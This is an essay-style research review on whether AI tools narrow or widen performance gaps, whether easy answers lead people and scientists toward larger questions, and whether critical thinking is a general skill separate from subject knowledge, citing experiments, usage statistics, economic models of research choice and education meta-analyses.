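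A study of freelancers seems to support the same conclusion, but it is much weaker evidence. GCDI's *How AI Is Changing What It Means to Learn*, an essay on a City University of New York website, describes low-skill freelancers who used language models on online job platforms. Their proposals covered more subjects in more sophisticated language, but they won fewer contracts than higher-skill freelancers who used the same tools, and their finished work got lower ratings. The essay calls this a "capability illusion" because the freelancers could produce expert-looking text but couldn't evaluate or improve it.

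Low-skill freelancers presumably also won less work before language models existed. To show that AI held them back, the researchers would have to compare the gap before and after, and the essay gives no figures for either period. The gap could also have a cause other than the freelancers' judgement. Once anyone can produce a polished proposal, clients learn little from polish and may rely on past reviews or price.

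Other studies of freelancing do not give a clear picture either. Manav Raj and colleagues analyzed millions of platform records, and Raj thinks AI is making up for gaps in skill, according to the business school publication Knowledge at Wharton. Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, found that in the kinds of work most exposed to AI, Upwork clients gave less weight to workers' skills and experience and more to price after ChatGPT's release.

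### Which ability made the difference

Past earnings and job ratings reflect many abilities at once, so some researchers have tried to measure particular abilities. Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, showed 732 participants photographs of 160 faces and asked how likely each person pictured was to be over 21. For some photographs, a randomly chosen group also saw an algorithm's estimate. The participants knew the algorithm was more accurate than the average person but less accurate than the best.

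People who were bad at judging ages gained most from the algorithm. But among equally skilled people, those who were *calibrated*, meaning that they had accurate beliefs about their own ability, gained more. Suppose two people each judge 60 per cent of faces correctly and the algorithm judges 75 per cent correctly. One knows how often she is wrong, so she accepts the algorithm's answer whenever it differs from hers and scores 75 per cent. The other believes he is right 90 per cent of the time, so he keeps his own answers and scores 60 per cent.

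The people who gained most had low ability and knew it. A calculation in *The ABCs of Who Benefits from Working with AI* suggests that if everyone judged their own ability accurately, the algorithm would reduce inequality in performance by nearly twice as much as it did. Knowing one's limits is part of critical thinking, so here one kind of good thinking did make AI more useful. But it worked mainly by helping people recognize when to give up their own answer, a less flattering role than it has in the popular argument.

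Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, come closer to testing reasoning itself. They reanalysed data on 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then while chatting with one of two language models. Working alone, people got 55.5 per cent right, OpenAI's GPT-4o got 71 per cent and Meta's much smaller Llama-3.1-8B got 39 per cent. People improved by about 24 percentage points with GPT-4o and 16 with Llama, so even a model that did worse than they did helped them.

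Weaker people again gained most. Riedl and Weidmann report that the variance between people fell by 59 per cent. Because variance is based on squared distances from the average, this amounts to a fall of about 35 per cent in the standard deviation. Part of the narrowing is a ceiling effect, because people who already get most questions right have little room to improve.

Riedl and Weidmann also estimated how much being good at solving problems alone still helps people who use AI. Suppose two people are one unit apart on their ability scale, and the weaker one has a 50 per cent chance of answering a question correctly. If both work alone, the stronger one has a 73 per cent chance. If both have AI help, and the question is hard enough that the weaker one still has a 50 per cent chance, the stronger one has a 61 per cent chance. On their scale, solo ability helped a little under half as much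 with AI as without it. For hard questions with checkable answers, then, AI acted as a substitute for thinking ability and reduced the advantage of having it.

Some people also did better with AI than their solo scores would predict, and those who did so on questions the AI could solve by itself tended to do so on questions it could not. Riedl and Weidmann call this skill *collaborative ability*. They estimate its correlation with solo ability at 0.34, which would mean that solo ability explains only about 12 per cent of the differences in collaborative ability.

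But each person in the main analysis answered only about three questions without AI, which is too few to measure ability well. Among people who answered six, the correlation was 0.64, which raises the share to about 41 per cent. Skill at working with AI seems to differ from skill at working alone, but how much is uncertain.

To find out what collaborative ability consists of, Riedl and Weidmann had language models score people's messages for signs that the writer was considering what the AI knew and what it needed to be told. People with higher scores did better with AI, but the researchers found no reliable link between the scores and how well people did alone. Psychologists call the capacity to reason about what others know and intend *theory of mind*, and it also predicts who does well in human teams.

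Collaborative ability also helped most on questions that the AI tended to get right, which suggests that it isn't mainly skill at catching the AI's mistakes. It sounds closer to the social skills that Gilman praises than to critical thinking. However, Riedl and Weidmann acknowledge that a clear and complete message may get a better reply even if its writer didn't consider what information the AI had.

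People may also be able to learn to work well with AI fairly quickly, in which case the skill is unlikely to stay scarce. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026), an experiment in education, participants who were better at stating their aims to an AI system and refining its replies got more out of it. Some training and guidance narrowed these differences without lowering average performance.

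### When the machine is better than the person

Most of these experiments compare people who have AI help with people who don't. An employer deciding whether to pay for human judgement also needs to know how well the AI would do alone.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments, mostly with AI that predated chatbots. On average, people did better with AI than without it, by 0.64 standard deviations, but the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. When people were better than the AI, the combination did better than people alone, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse.

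Suppose a doctor gets 70 of 100 diagnoses right, an AI system gets 85, and the doctor using the system gets 80. The doctor gets ten more right and will probably be glad of the help, but the patients would have got five more correct diagnoses from the system alone.

In *AutoAnalysis*, the same researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the exercise for generative AI. They had AI agents find the studies, read them and extract the numbers, and checked samples of the work themselves. Across 420 papers, people with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people without it, which puts the average person with AI ahead of about 70 per cent of those working alone. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Leaving out unusual experiments reduces this shortfall to 0.20.

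These averages cover very different tasks and draw only on peer-reviewed papers, which tend to appear long after the models they test. Still, the results challenge the idea that a person's judgement adds value to a good machine's answers. As models improve, they outperform people on more tasks, and on those tasks the average person who steps in lowers performance.

In *AutoAnalysis*, though, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. This suggests that a person may add more by doing a separate part of the work than by reviewing the AI's output, although the researchers treat such comparisons as ideas to test.

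Conversation may help too. Riedl and Weidmann's participants did better with GPT-4o than GPT-4o did alone. Riedl and Weidmann also reanalysed an older experiment with 1,621 people, some of whom got an AI recommendation with an explanation but couldn't reply to it. On every question the AI got wrong, those people did worse than people without AI. They gained almost entirely by accepting the AI's correct answers, and got only 21 to 38 per cent of the improvement possible if they had always known whether to trust the AI or themselves.

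### Using an answer and choosing among suggestions

Otis and colleagues suggest why their findings differ from the earlier ones. In a narrow task, they argue, an AI system's advice is mostly good or mostly bad, so people who follow it tend to gain or lose together. A business owner who can ask about anything gets a mixture of good and bad advice and has to pick out the few suggestions that fit. On this account, AI narrows differences in performance when people can use its answers as given, but widens them when people have to choose among those answers.

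The support agents do not fit this pattern neatly, because they also chose which suggestions to follow, accepting only 38 per cent on average. Productivity rose by nearly 25 per cent among the agents who followed the most suggestions in their first month, compared with 10 per cent among those who followed the fewest. If the suggestions caused that difference, most of them were good, and an agent with poor judgement lost little by accepting them. The tool had also learned from the company's best agents and could refer to its technical documents, whereas GPT-4 had no information about a particular owner's food stall except what the owner typed.

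The experiment with faces complicates this further, because its participants had to decide how far to trust the algorithm and the weaker ones still gained most. Deciding whether to trust one answer may be easier than working out which of two dozen sensible-sounding suggestions suits one's own business.

The explanation is plausible, but it rests mainly on the Kenyan experiment, with some weak support from the freelancers. The settings also differ in country, AI model, length and measure of success, and any of these might account for the contrast. A better test would give similar people the same mixed advice and, for half of them, mark the parts that suit their case. If the explanation is right, the gap between stronger and weaker people should grow only among those who have to sort the advice themselves.

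It also matters what the researchers meant by "stronger". Most of them did not measure reasoning.

| Study | How the researchers identified stronger people | Did this measure reasoning? | Who gained more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Speed, problems solved and customer satisfaction in the previous three months | No, only past performance in the same job | Weaker agents |
| Otis and colleagues | Earlier revenue and profit | No, only past business results | Stronger owners |
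| Caplin and colleagues | Accuracy at judging ages, and beliefs about that accuracy | Only in part: one narrow skill and self-knowledge | Weaker people, and calibrated people of equal ability |
| Riedl and Weidmann | Answers to mathematics, physics and moral questions without help | Yes, mixed with knowledge of the subjects | Weaker people |

Otis and colleagues report the only clear case in which stronger people gained more, but nobody tested how well those people could think. The stronger people may have gained more because of good judgement, knowledge of the local market or money to spend. Where researchers did test problem-solving, AI reduced the advantage of being good at it. That test used multiple-choice questions, and Riedl and Weidmann say the balance may already be different in open-ended tasks and longer collaborations.

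The tools in these four studies are also old. The support agents used a GPT model from 2020 or 2021, the Kenyan owners used GPT-4 in its 2023 version, and Riedl and Weidmann's data come from models released in 2024. Newer systems could weaken the one result that favours stronger people. Otis and colleagues suggest that an assistant with more relevant training data and better instructions might reduce or reverse the weaker owners' losses. For example, an assistant that could see a shop's accounts and ask about its customers before suggesting a discount would make many of the choices that the weaker owners made badly.

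## Whether cheap answers turn attention to larger questions

An assistant that made good choices for a shopkeeper would also save her time. According to the popular argument, she and everyone else who gets answers easily will spend that time on larger questions. Kelly, Choudary and Van Alstyne could offer only impressions of whether people do this. AI companies have since published figures on what people ask chatbots, and several groups of researchers have checked whether scientists now study different things.

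### Answers also use up attention

In 1971 the economist Herbert Simon wrote that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention", because information uses up the attention of whoever receives it. An answer that is quick to find therefore still takes time to read. Suppose an answer used to take an hour to find and five minutes to read, and a chatbot cuts the search to one minute. Someone who looked up two things a day spent 130 minutes on them. If she now asks 25 questions a day because asking is easy, she spends 150 minutes and has less time for large questions than before.

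At Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, some of the attention that AI saved has gone into watching the AI. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August interactive AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Reading everything their agents wrote would take even non-technical employees half the working week, so employees have built tools to keep track of the agents. Few companies use AI as heavily as Anthropic.

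Kelly's observation that each answer led to three to five new questions has some support in theory. *A framework for single and multi-agent human-AI curiosity ecosystems* (Monosov, 2026) describes a model by the psychologist Kou Murayama in which facts form a network and a learner picks them up in random order. Every link from a fact she knows to one she doesn't is a gap she could notice. If a subject has 100 facts, each linked to ten others, she has about 90 gaps when she knows 10 facts, about 250 when she knows 50, and about 90 again when she knows 90. So until she knows half the facts, learning more leaves her with more to ask.

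But those questions may all be small. A man on a blood thinner asks a chatbot whether he can take ibuprofen and learns that he should avoid it. He then wants to know what to take instead, how much of it is safe, and whether he should also avoid the gel he rubs on his knee. One answer has led to three new questions, as Kelly found, but a pharmacist could answer all three in a minute.

### What people ask chatbots

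OpenAI sorts messages to ChatGPT into "asking" (seeking information), "doing" (wanting it to produce something) and "expressing" (sharing views or feelings) (*Signals individual data*, 2026). According to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), "asking" is the largest category outside work, while people at work are more than twice as likely to send "doing" messages. The leading topics are practical guidance, writing and information-seeking. Figures from 2025 in United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* put practical guidance at about 29 per cent of messages and tutoring alone at about 10 per cent. Information-seeking had grown from 14 to 24 per cent.

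Anthropic (2026) published a more detailed breakdown in June. Seventeen per cent of conversations with Claude mainly produced an explanation, 15 per cent a document or report and 11 per cent guidance. Nearly half of personal conversations mainly produced an explanation or a recommendation. Requests for recipes were 2.3 times as common at 6 p.m. as on average, and people most often asked for sleep advice at about 5 a.m. Questions about tax were eight times as common on the day before the American tax deadline as on an ordinary day in May.

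Anthropic's data also give a rough idea of how people use a chatbot in their spare time. Personal use rises from about 35 per cent of conversations on weekdays to just under 50 per cent at weekends, when people ask for fewer slide decks and more emotional support, medical information and investment advice. Conversations about starting a business, which is an open-ended task, also peak on Saturday and Sunday, so some people seem to use free time for larger questions. But most weekend topics, though important to the person asking, are not hard, novel or open-ended.

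People are using Claude for a wider range of tasks, but not for harder ones. The ten most common tasks fell from 24 to 19 per cent of traffic in the three months to February 2026, and The Decoder describes usage as "spreading out but getting simpler".

These figures are weak evidence against the popular claim. None of the categories separates large questions from small ones, and an "explanation" could be about a dishwasher or free will. Someone who settles a tax question in a minute may also think about larger questions on a walk, where no company can record it. But if easy access to answers were leading many people to larger questions, one would expect some sign of it in records of what they ask.

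### Whether quick answers spoil the taste for slow ones

Monosov, a neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins University, looks at how a person's past questions might affect the next one she chooses. In his framework, the appeal of a question depends on how much uncertainty the answer would remove immediately, how much time and effort finding it would take, and what it might lead to later. It also depends on the value of leaving the question open, as when a person would rather not know a genetic test result. People weigh these factors differently, and Monosov suggests that the weights shift with experience.

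Suppose someone can look up a sports result or work on a difficult problem in her field. The lookup scores 4 for immediate satisfaction, 1 for effort and 0 for later benefit. The difficult problem scores 1, 5 and 8. If she weighs all three equally, the lookup is worth 4 − 1 + 0 = 3 and the difficult problem 1 − 5 + 8 = 4, so she chooses the problem. The table shows what happens if months of instant answers change her weights in either of two ways.

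| | Weight on immediate satisfaction | Weight on cost | Weight on later benefit | Value of the lookup | Value of the difficult problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| She gets used to easy answers | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| She has effort to spare | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 4.2 | 4.6 |

In the second row, quick rewards have made her impatient and less willing to make an effort, so she chooses the lookup. Monosov calls this habituation. In the third row she is just as impatient, but easy questions take so little energy that she minds the occasional demanding one less, and she still chooses the difficult problem. Monosov does not predict which will happen and has no data on whether people's weights shift at all. He proposes an experiment that would control the kind of questions people have recently asked and then record what they choose to ask over the following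 days.

The framework shows that fluent answers could keep people from looking further, as Choudary and Van Alstyne worry, even if people asked more questions than ever. For example, someone in the second row might ask fifty questions a day but avoid any that would take a week to answer.

### How a moderately good AI can make researchers less ambitious

In *A Quest for Knowledge*, the economists Carnehl and Schneider (2024) model how scientists choose questions. They treat every question as a point on a line. Each has one answer, and neighbouring questions tend to have similar answers. For example, the questions might be what a drug does at each possible dose. Scientists who know its effects at 10 mg and 50 mg can make a fair guess about 30 mg, but a poor one about 100 mg.

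Carnehl and Schneider measure how poor a guess is by its variance, which is zero for a known answer and rises as the truth becomes likely to lie further from the guess. Beyond the last known answer, the variance equals the distance from it. Between two known answers a distance X apart, the variance at distance d from one of them is

d(X − d)/X.

This variance is zero at both ends and highest in the middle, where it is X/4. People such as doctors act on a guess only if its variance is at most q, the most uncertainty they will accept.

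Suppose X is 6 and q is 1. The variance at the midpoint is 3 × 3/6 = 1.5, which makes the answer there too uncertain to act on. The variance falls to 1 at about 1.27 from either end, so people can act on questions within that distance of an end, but not on those in the middle 3.46. If a researcher then finds the answer at the midpoint, two gaps of 3 remain. The variance in each never exceeds 0.75, so people can act on every question in the stretch.

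The value of acting on a guess is 1 minus the variance divided by q. Over the whole stretch, the discovery raises the total value of what people know by 1.85, from 1.15 to 3.

The researcher could instead go beyond the last known answer. With q at 1, a discovery at distance d from it is worth d − d²/6. The first term counts the new questions that now lie between two known answers, and the second subtracts the uncertainty that remains about them. A longer step covers more questions but leaves people less sure about each, so the value rises from 1.33 for a step of 2 to 1.5 for a step of 3, then falls back to 1.33 for a step of 4. Even the best step is worth less than filling the gap of 6, so the researcher fills the gap first.

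Research also takes more effort the further it goes from what is already known, so once the wide gaps are gone, researchers in the model move outwards in steps of 2 to 3. Even if research took almost no effort, they would not go further than 3. In this model, saving researchers effort makes their questions more novel, but only up to a limit, because people have little use for an isolated fact far from everything else they know.

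Carnehl and Schneider conclude that researchers choose questions that are too narrow for society's good, because they ignore how a distant discovery would help later researchers. They suggest that funders should sometimes pay for "moonshots", discoveries far from existing knowledge that later researchers then connect to it. *A Simplified Quest for Knowledge* disputes this. In its version of the model, moonshots are never best on a direct comparison of benefits, and the case for them depends on the cost of research and its effects on later work.

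In *A Quest for AI Knowledge*, Joshua Gans (2025) adds AI to the model. He assumes that an AI system can perfectly answer any question that lies between two known answers that are close enough together, and is no help otherwise. The AI's range is the largest gap it can handle. The people who apply knowledge use the AI, while scientists still make the discoveries. A step within the AI's range leaves no uncertainty, so it is worth its full length. The table gives the values when q is 1 and research is nearly free.

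| AI's range | Value of a step exactly as long as the range | Value of a step of 3 | What the researcher does |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 1.5 | Takes a step of 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | Ignores the AI and takes a step of 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | Shortens the step to 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | Lengthens the step to 4 |

If the AI's range is below 1.5, it is too short for the researcher to adjust to. Between 1.5 and 3, she does better to choose a less novel question, because the AI can then fill in everything between that question and what people already know. The AI makes her more ambitious only when its range exceeds 3. Gans calls this adjustment "working to the AI". So if easy answers lead to larger questions in this model, they first lead to smaller ones as the range grows.

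Gans regards the shorter step as efficient, since 2 is more than 1.5. But he finds that a funder who cared about future discoveries would still prefer the longer step for some time after scientists had shortened theirs. In a companion paper on economic growth, *Growth in AI Knowledge* (2025), he concludes that AI with limited coverage may make research more efficient in the short run while slowing the arrival of new ideas.

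Gans also says that the middle stage disappears if research is expensive enough, but his own assumptions seem to rule that out. Suppose high costs limit a researcher to a step of 2.5, and the AI's range is 2.4. If she shortens her step to 2.4, she removes all the uncertainty over that distance and also pays slightly less for the research. This is worth doing at any level of cost, so an AI whose range falls just short of the step researchers would otherwise take always makes them a little less ambitious.

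Some research already follows what AI does well. In *Claude-shaped science*, a guest article on Anthropic's website, the physicist Schwartz (2026) describes how he let Claude look for the problems that suited it best. He ended up with a toolkit for exact calculations and found uses for it in ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. At first, many of these connections were correct but unremarkable, and he needed experts in each field to steer the work towards questions they cared about.

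### If AI does more than fill gaps

Gans assumes that AI only fills gaps between known answers. He bases this on the view, common when he wrote, that language models recombine what they have read. That view is harder to defend now. Schwartz mentions that models may be solving longstanding problems, and his examples include an OpenAI model's disproof of a geometry conjecture.

Part of Gans's argument may still hold despite this. A problem can be hard yet close to what people know, and a proof starts from results mathematicians already have. The line in Gans's model measures only novelty, so the model can't account for a question that is close to known answers but took eighty years to settle. Every question on the line also has exactly one answer, which excludes the open-ended questions that many defenders of the popular claim have in mind.

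If AI can also answer questions beyond what is already known, the advice to researchers changes. A scientist who stays closer to existing knowledge to suit the AI would then be working on just the questions it could answer without her. She would have to choose questions too far from existing knowledge for the AI to answer, or choose them for reasons the model leaves out, such as their importance to patients. That could turn attention to larger questions, as is popularly predicted, but only among people who can work that far from existing knowledge, and only until AI can answer those questions too.

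Time saved on routine work may not go into deeper thinking either. In *The unintended consequences of large language models as a labor-augmenting technology*, Duede, Gross and colleagues (2026) use another model to show that faster work makes researchers' time more valuable. If a paper takes six months, a researcher who spends an extra month improving it gives up a sixth of the next one. If AI cuts the time to two months, she gives up half a paper, so she has a stronger reason to stop polishing and move on. In their model, researchers also become choosier about what they publish if AI mainly helps them find promising projects, and less choosy if it mainly helps them write up data they already have.

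### What scientists do with AI

Studies by two AI companies suggest that scientists use chatbots mostly for the routine parts of their work. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 scientists on a ChatGPT plan for academics. Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's scientific messages. Anthropic examined about 207,000 research sessions for *How scientists use Claude* (2026). Data analysis accounted for 33.7 per cent of Claude sessions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026). But the scientists Anthropic surveyed rated coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to their results than data analysis.

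Liao and colleagues found that scientists exploring new directions often asked the AI to propose what to investigate. When they had a specific question, they usually supplied it themselves and asked the AI to refine or evaluate it. So scientists are handing over part of the search for a large question and keeping more control over the narrower step that follows. Handing over routine work could still give them more time for ideas, as the popular argument holds.

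Scientists' publications are a better guide to where their attention goes. Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*, followed 775,323 scientists, mainly in biomedicine. On average, each published in 2.3 fields in 2022 and 2.8 in 2025, about 16 per cent more than expected from the earlier trend. The share who published in a field new to them rose from 30.4 to 35.5 per cent.

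It isn't clear that AI caused this. Zheng and colleagues identified heavy users by estimating how much of each scientist's writing resembled a language model's. These scientists were already working across more fields than others before chatbots spread, though the gap widened afterwards. Exploration increased most clearly among established scientists, while junior researchers stayed about as close to their earlier work as before. Statements of who did what on each paper listed software and validation roles more often and conceptual roles less often, which one would not expect if AI were freeing more team members to think about the large questions.

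Publishing in more fields also doesn't mean asking larger questions, and science as a whole can become narrower even as individual scientists work more broadly. Suppose four scientists each study a different topic. AI makes it easy to enter new fields, and soon all four are writing about the same two topics, which have plenty of data. Each scientist now covers twice as many topics, but the group covers two instead of four. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) analyzed 41.3 million papers and found a similar pattern. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers and got nearly five times as many citations as those who didn't, but their work as a whole concentrated on areas rich in data. The analysis covers several generations of AI, so much of this narrowing is unrelated to chatbots.

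Later studies disagree about whether language models have added to the narrowing. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the vocabulary of pairs of papers in a collection of 2.5 million from 2015 to 2025. In physics and mathematics, papers remained as different from each other as before. Computer science papers grew steadily more alike, but that trend began long before ChatGPT. Papers in health and life sciences also seemed to converge quickly after 2022. Much of that similarity came from standard passages about licences, data and authors' roles, and removing 105 such phrases eliminated most of the apparent convergence.

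Zheng and colleagues even found that papers spread more evenly across topics after 2022. The main exception is medicine, where a study of 39 million papers found that topics drew closer together again after a brief expansion. That study used abstracts, which rarely include passages about licences, so the error that Bekkerman and colleagues discovered probably doesn't explain its result. But its researchers acknowledge that their measure is coarse. The evidence on whole fields is therefore mixed, and any change since 2022 is so small that its direction depends on the measure used.

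### Which of the AI's suggestions scientists would pursue

*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which includes the study of 39 million papers, also surveyed scientists. The researchers took the central puzzle from each of 121,640 recent preprints (papers posted before peer review) and asked 26 language models to suggest hypotheses. They then invited the preprints' authors to rate five of the hypotheses for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and to say how willing they would be to pursue each one. Of the 6,749 scientists who took part, 5,259 gave usable ratings.

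Scientists preferred ideas that were likely to be true. In a statistical model of their willingness to pursue an idea, its probability of being true had about two and a half times the weight of its novelty. They were also more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own, even though they rated those as less novel. The preference for probable ideas was strongest in biology and medicine, where a failed experiment can be expensive.

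Hypotheses from reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were as varied as those of the human authors. Bao and colleagues therefore suggest that a field could narrow because of which AI suggestions people select, even if the suggestions are diverse. This resembles the future described in the popular argument, where machines supply possibilities and people choose among them, but here people tended to choose the safer ones.

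The survey has limits. The scientists knew that the hypotheses came from AI, but they may be just as cautious about their own ideas or a colleague's. They also said only what they would be willing to pursue, which may differ from what they actually pursue. And most of them work in biology or medicine, so the result may not hold for mathematicians, who don't need a laboratory's budget to test an idea.

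People bring chatbots a growing variety of mostly small questions, and scientists publish in more fields than they used to, but no study here yet shows either group moving towards larger questions, meaning ones that are harder, more novel or more open-ended. The caution that Bao and colleagues found, and Schwartz's search for problems that suit Claude, look more like the middle stage of Gans's model than the last. However, the studies of published work end in 2025, and researchers began many of those papers when AI was much weaker than it is now. If Gans is right that only a strong AI makes researchers more ambitious, the effect would first appear in papers that scientists are writing today.

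## Whether thinking is a skill separate from knowledge

The scientists who chose among AI-written hypotheses for Bao and colleagues judged ideas in fields they had studied for years. The popular argument is that choosing and judging well is a general ability people can learn separately from expert knowledge. Philosophers and psychologists debated this long before chatbots existed, and researchers have run hundreds of relevant teaching experiments.

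### What critical thinking consists of

The American philosopher John Dewey, who made critical thinking a goal of education, described it in 1910 as "active, persistent and careful consideration" of a belief in light of the grounds for it. He mostly had in mind people working things out from their own observations. The philosopher Robert Ennis later defined it as reflective thinking about what to believe or do. He included judging other people's claims, which is closer to what someone does with a chatbot's answer. *Critical Thinking* (Facione, 1990) reported an expert panel's consensus for the American Philosophical Association. The panel distinguished a critical thinker's skills from the *dispositions*, the attitudes and habits that lead a person to use those skills. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Critical Thinking* treats all of these as versions of the same idea, careful thinking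 directed at a goal.

One of Dewey's examples helps to separate thinking from knowledge. A student washed some tumblers in hot soapy water and stood them upside down on a plate. Bubbles came out from under the rims and then went back in. The student guessed that cold air had got into the tumblers on the way to the plate and was expanding as the glass warmed it. To test this, the student shook some tumblers to let cold air in and held others mouth down to keep it out. Only the first group produced bubbles on the outside.

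The student needed knowledge of the subject to make the guess, because it depended on knowing that air expands when heated. Testing the guess took a general habit, comparing cases that differ in just one respect, which would be a good way to check an idea about almost anything. Other general habits are looking for alternative explanations and knowing how often one is wrong. The second of these helped people get more from an algorithm in the experiment on judging ages. The student also had to be willing to test the guess, and most people would not have bothered.

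People can have the ability to reason well without the disposition to do it. The encyclopedia entry describes a women's studies class whose students could see what was wrong with the Cinderella story but still believed in love at first sight in their own lives. The philosopher Richard Paul complained that lessons in analysing arguments can make students better at attacking views they already dislike. So a person may score well on a reasoning test and still accept whatever a chatbot tells her, or question it only when she doesn't like the answer.

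### The case that thinking depends on knowledge

The case against a general thinking skill has three well-known defenders. John McPeck, a philosopher of education, attacked the teaching of thinking as a separate subject in 1981. The psychologist Daniel Willingham and the literary scholar E. D. Hirsch argued from research on memory and learning. Their arguments fit together like this:

1. People always think about something in particular.
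2. What counts as good thinking differs from one subject to another.
3. When a principle does hold in several subjects, people who learned it in one often fail to notice that it applies in another.
4. Noticing and applying a principle both take knowledge that a person already has in memory.
5. Being able to look something up does not replace knowing it.

Therefore people cannot learn to think well in general without learning particular subjects.

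McPeck relied heavily on premise 1, that thinking is always about something in particular, and inferred that general thinking skills cannot exist. The premise is true, but the conclusion does not follow. His critics pointed out that writing is also always about something in particular, yet schools can teach a good deal about writing that is useful whatever the subject. McPeck never explained why thinking should be different. He did not apply his argument to dispositions, and accepted that a person could have a general readiness to suspend judgement.

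Premise 2 is partly true. Mathematicians solving an equation use quite different standards from art historians deciding whether a painting is a genuine Picasso. In an example from Willingham's work reported by KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, history students have to interpret a document in light of who wrote it, whereas in science the method matters more than the source. But Willingham accepts that some principles hold in every field. If everyone with a certain disease has a fever, it does not follow that everyone with a fever has the disease, and the same kind of inference is also wrong in law or plumbing.

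The evidence is strongest on premise 3, which concerns *transfer*, the use of a skill learned in one subject on problems in another. In American Educator's *How Can Educators Teach Critical Thinking?* (2020), Willingham describes an experiment in which people had to work out how to destroy a tumour with a ray that would also damage the healthy tissue around it. One solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Some people had just read a story about rebels attacking a fortress, which offered a perfect analogy, but they still couldn't solve the problem. Nearly everyone solved it once the researchers mentioned that the story might help, so they could easily apply the idea but hadn't thought to use it.

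The same thing happens with simple statistics. People understand that they can judge whether dice are loaded better from twenty throws than from two. Yet when they hear that a student did badly on two mathematics tests, they conclude that the student is bad at mathematics.

In the nineteenth century, teachers defended Latin by saying it trained pupils to think logically. The psychologist Edward Thorndike compared pupils' test scores in autumn and spring and found that taking Latin made no difference. A recent meta-analysis of computer programming did find modest gains in mathematics, reasoning and creative thinking, though none in literacy. People who spend longer in school also score higher on intelligence tests, so schooling may improve some general ability, but Willingham says researchers have been unable to identify which.

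The right teaching helps students apply what they learn to new problems. In one experiment, business students compared a story about an international shipping negotiation with one about a spring holiday negotiation. The same kind of contract solved the problem in both. Two weeks later, these students were more likely to use that solution in a new case than students who had only read the stories. Willingham concludes that teachers should pick specific skills in each subject and have students practise them for three to five years.

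Premise 4 explains why a person can know the right principle and still be unable to apply it. Everyone who has taken a course in scientific method knows that the two groups in an experiment should be alike except for the treatment. But no two groups are alike in every way, so the researcher has to know which differences matter. For an experiment on memory, that means knowing what affects memory. Experts have the same difficulty outside their own field. Neurologists, for example, do not diagnose heart patients well, although they do better than novices.

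Premise 5 is the one that chatbots test. *'You Can Always Look It Up' ... or Can You?* (Hirsch, 2000) disputes the belief that pupils who do a few projects in depth will pick up all-purpose skills such as analysing and problem-solving, and can look up the facts when they need them. Hirsch argued that people need knowledge to look things up well. Someone using an encyclopedia in 2000 had to know the right word to search for and then understand an entry written for better-informed readers. A chatbot removes much of that difficulty, because it accepts a vague description and will explain its answer as simply as the reader likes. But a man who doesn't know that his blood thinner can interact with a painkiller has no reason to mention the blood thinner when he asks about his knee. A good chatbot may ask him what else he takes, but if it doesn't, he won't notice that anything is missing.

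McPeck's conclusion is stronger than the premises support. Kuncel, a psychologist who reviewed the evidence on tests of critical thinking, rejects the idea of one broad ability that applies to every task but finds good support for a limited set of specific skills, such as knowing that correlation does not necessarily mean causation. These skills help with many decisions, though a person often also needs knowledge of the task to get far.

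### What teaching experiments have found

If thinking depended entirely on the subject, courses in general critical thinking would achieve nothing. Philip Abrami and colleagues tested this in 2015 by pooling experiments that compared students who had lessons in critical thinking with students who did not. Clearing House Unterricht's *Critical Thinking as an Instructional Goal* (2023), a summary from the Technical University of Munich, gives their results as effect sizes, which measure the difference between the groups in standard deviations. An effect of 0.30 means the average student who had the lessons would score higher than about 62 per cent of those who did not.

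| How teachers taught critical thinking | Effect size | Number of results |
|---|---|---|
| On its own, with no particular subject | 0.26 | 44 |
| Within a subject, explaining the principles | 0.29 | 152 |
| Within a subject, without explaining the principles | 0.23 | 61 |
| General lessons combined with a subject | 0.38 | 84 |

General courses did about as well as subject-based ones, and courses that combined the two did best, but the differences between the four types of course could be due to chance. The table has 341 results, the same number that Abrami and colleagues had for general critical thinking skills, so its results apparently come from general tests. If so, students who learned to reason within a subject improved on general tests too, which is good evidence that some part of thinking is general.

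However, the average effect was much larger on tests of critical thinking about a particular subject (0.57) than on tests of general skills (0.30) or dispositions (0.23). These figures come from different sets of studies, and nobody tested whether the differences could be due to chance, but they are what one would expect if students learn to think best about whatever they have been studying.

Willingham also objects that such experiments seldom test transfer, because the final test usually contains the same sort of task that the students have just practised. Abrami and colleagues' figures fit this suspicion. Courses lasting two days or less had an average effect of 0.66, compared with 0.23 for courses lasting more than a semester. It would be surprising if the shortest courses improved students' thinking more than the longest ones did, but they could have prepared students better for a test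 that followed immediately. However, there were only 13 results for the shortest courses, so the difference could also be due to chance.

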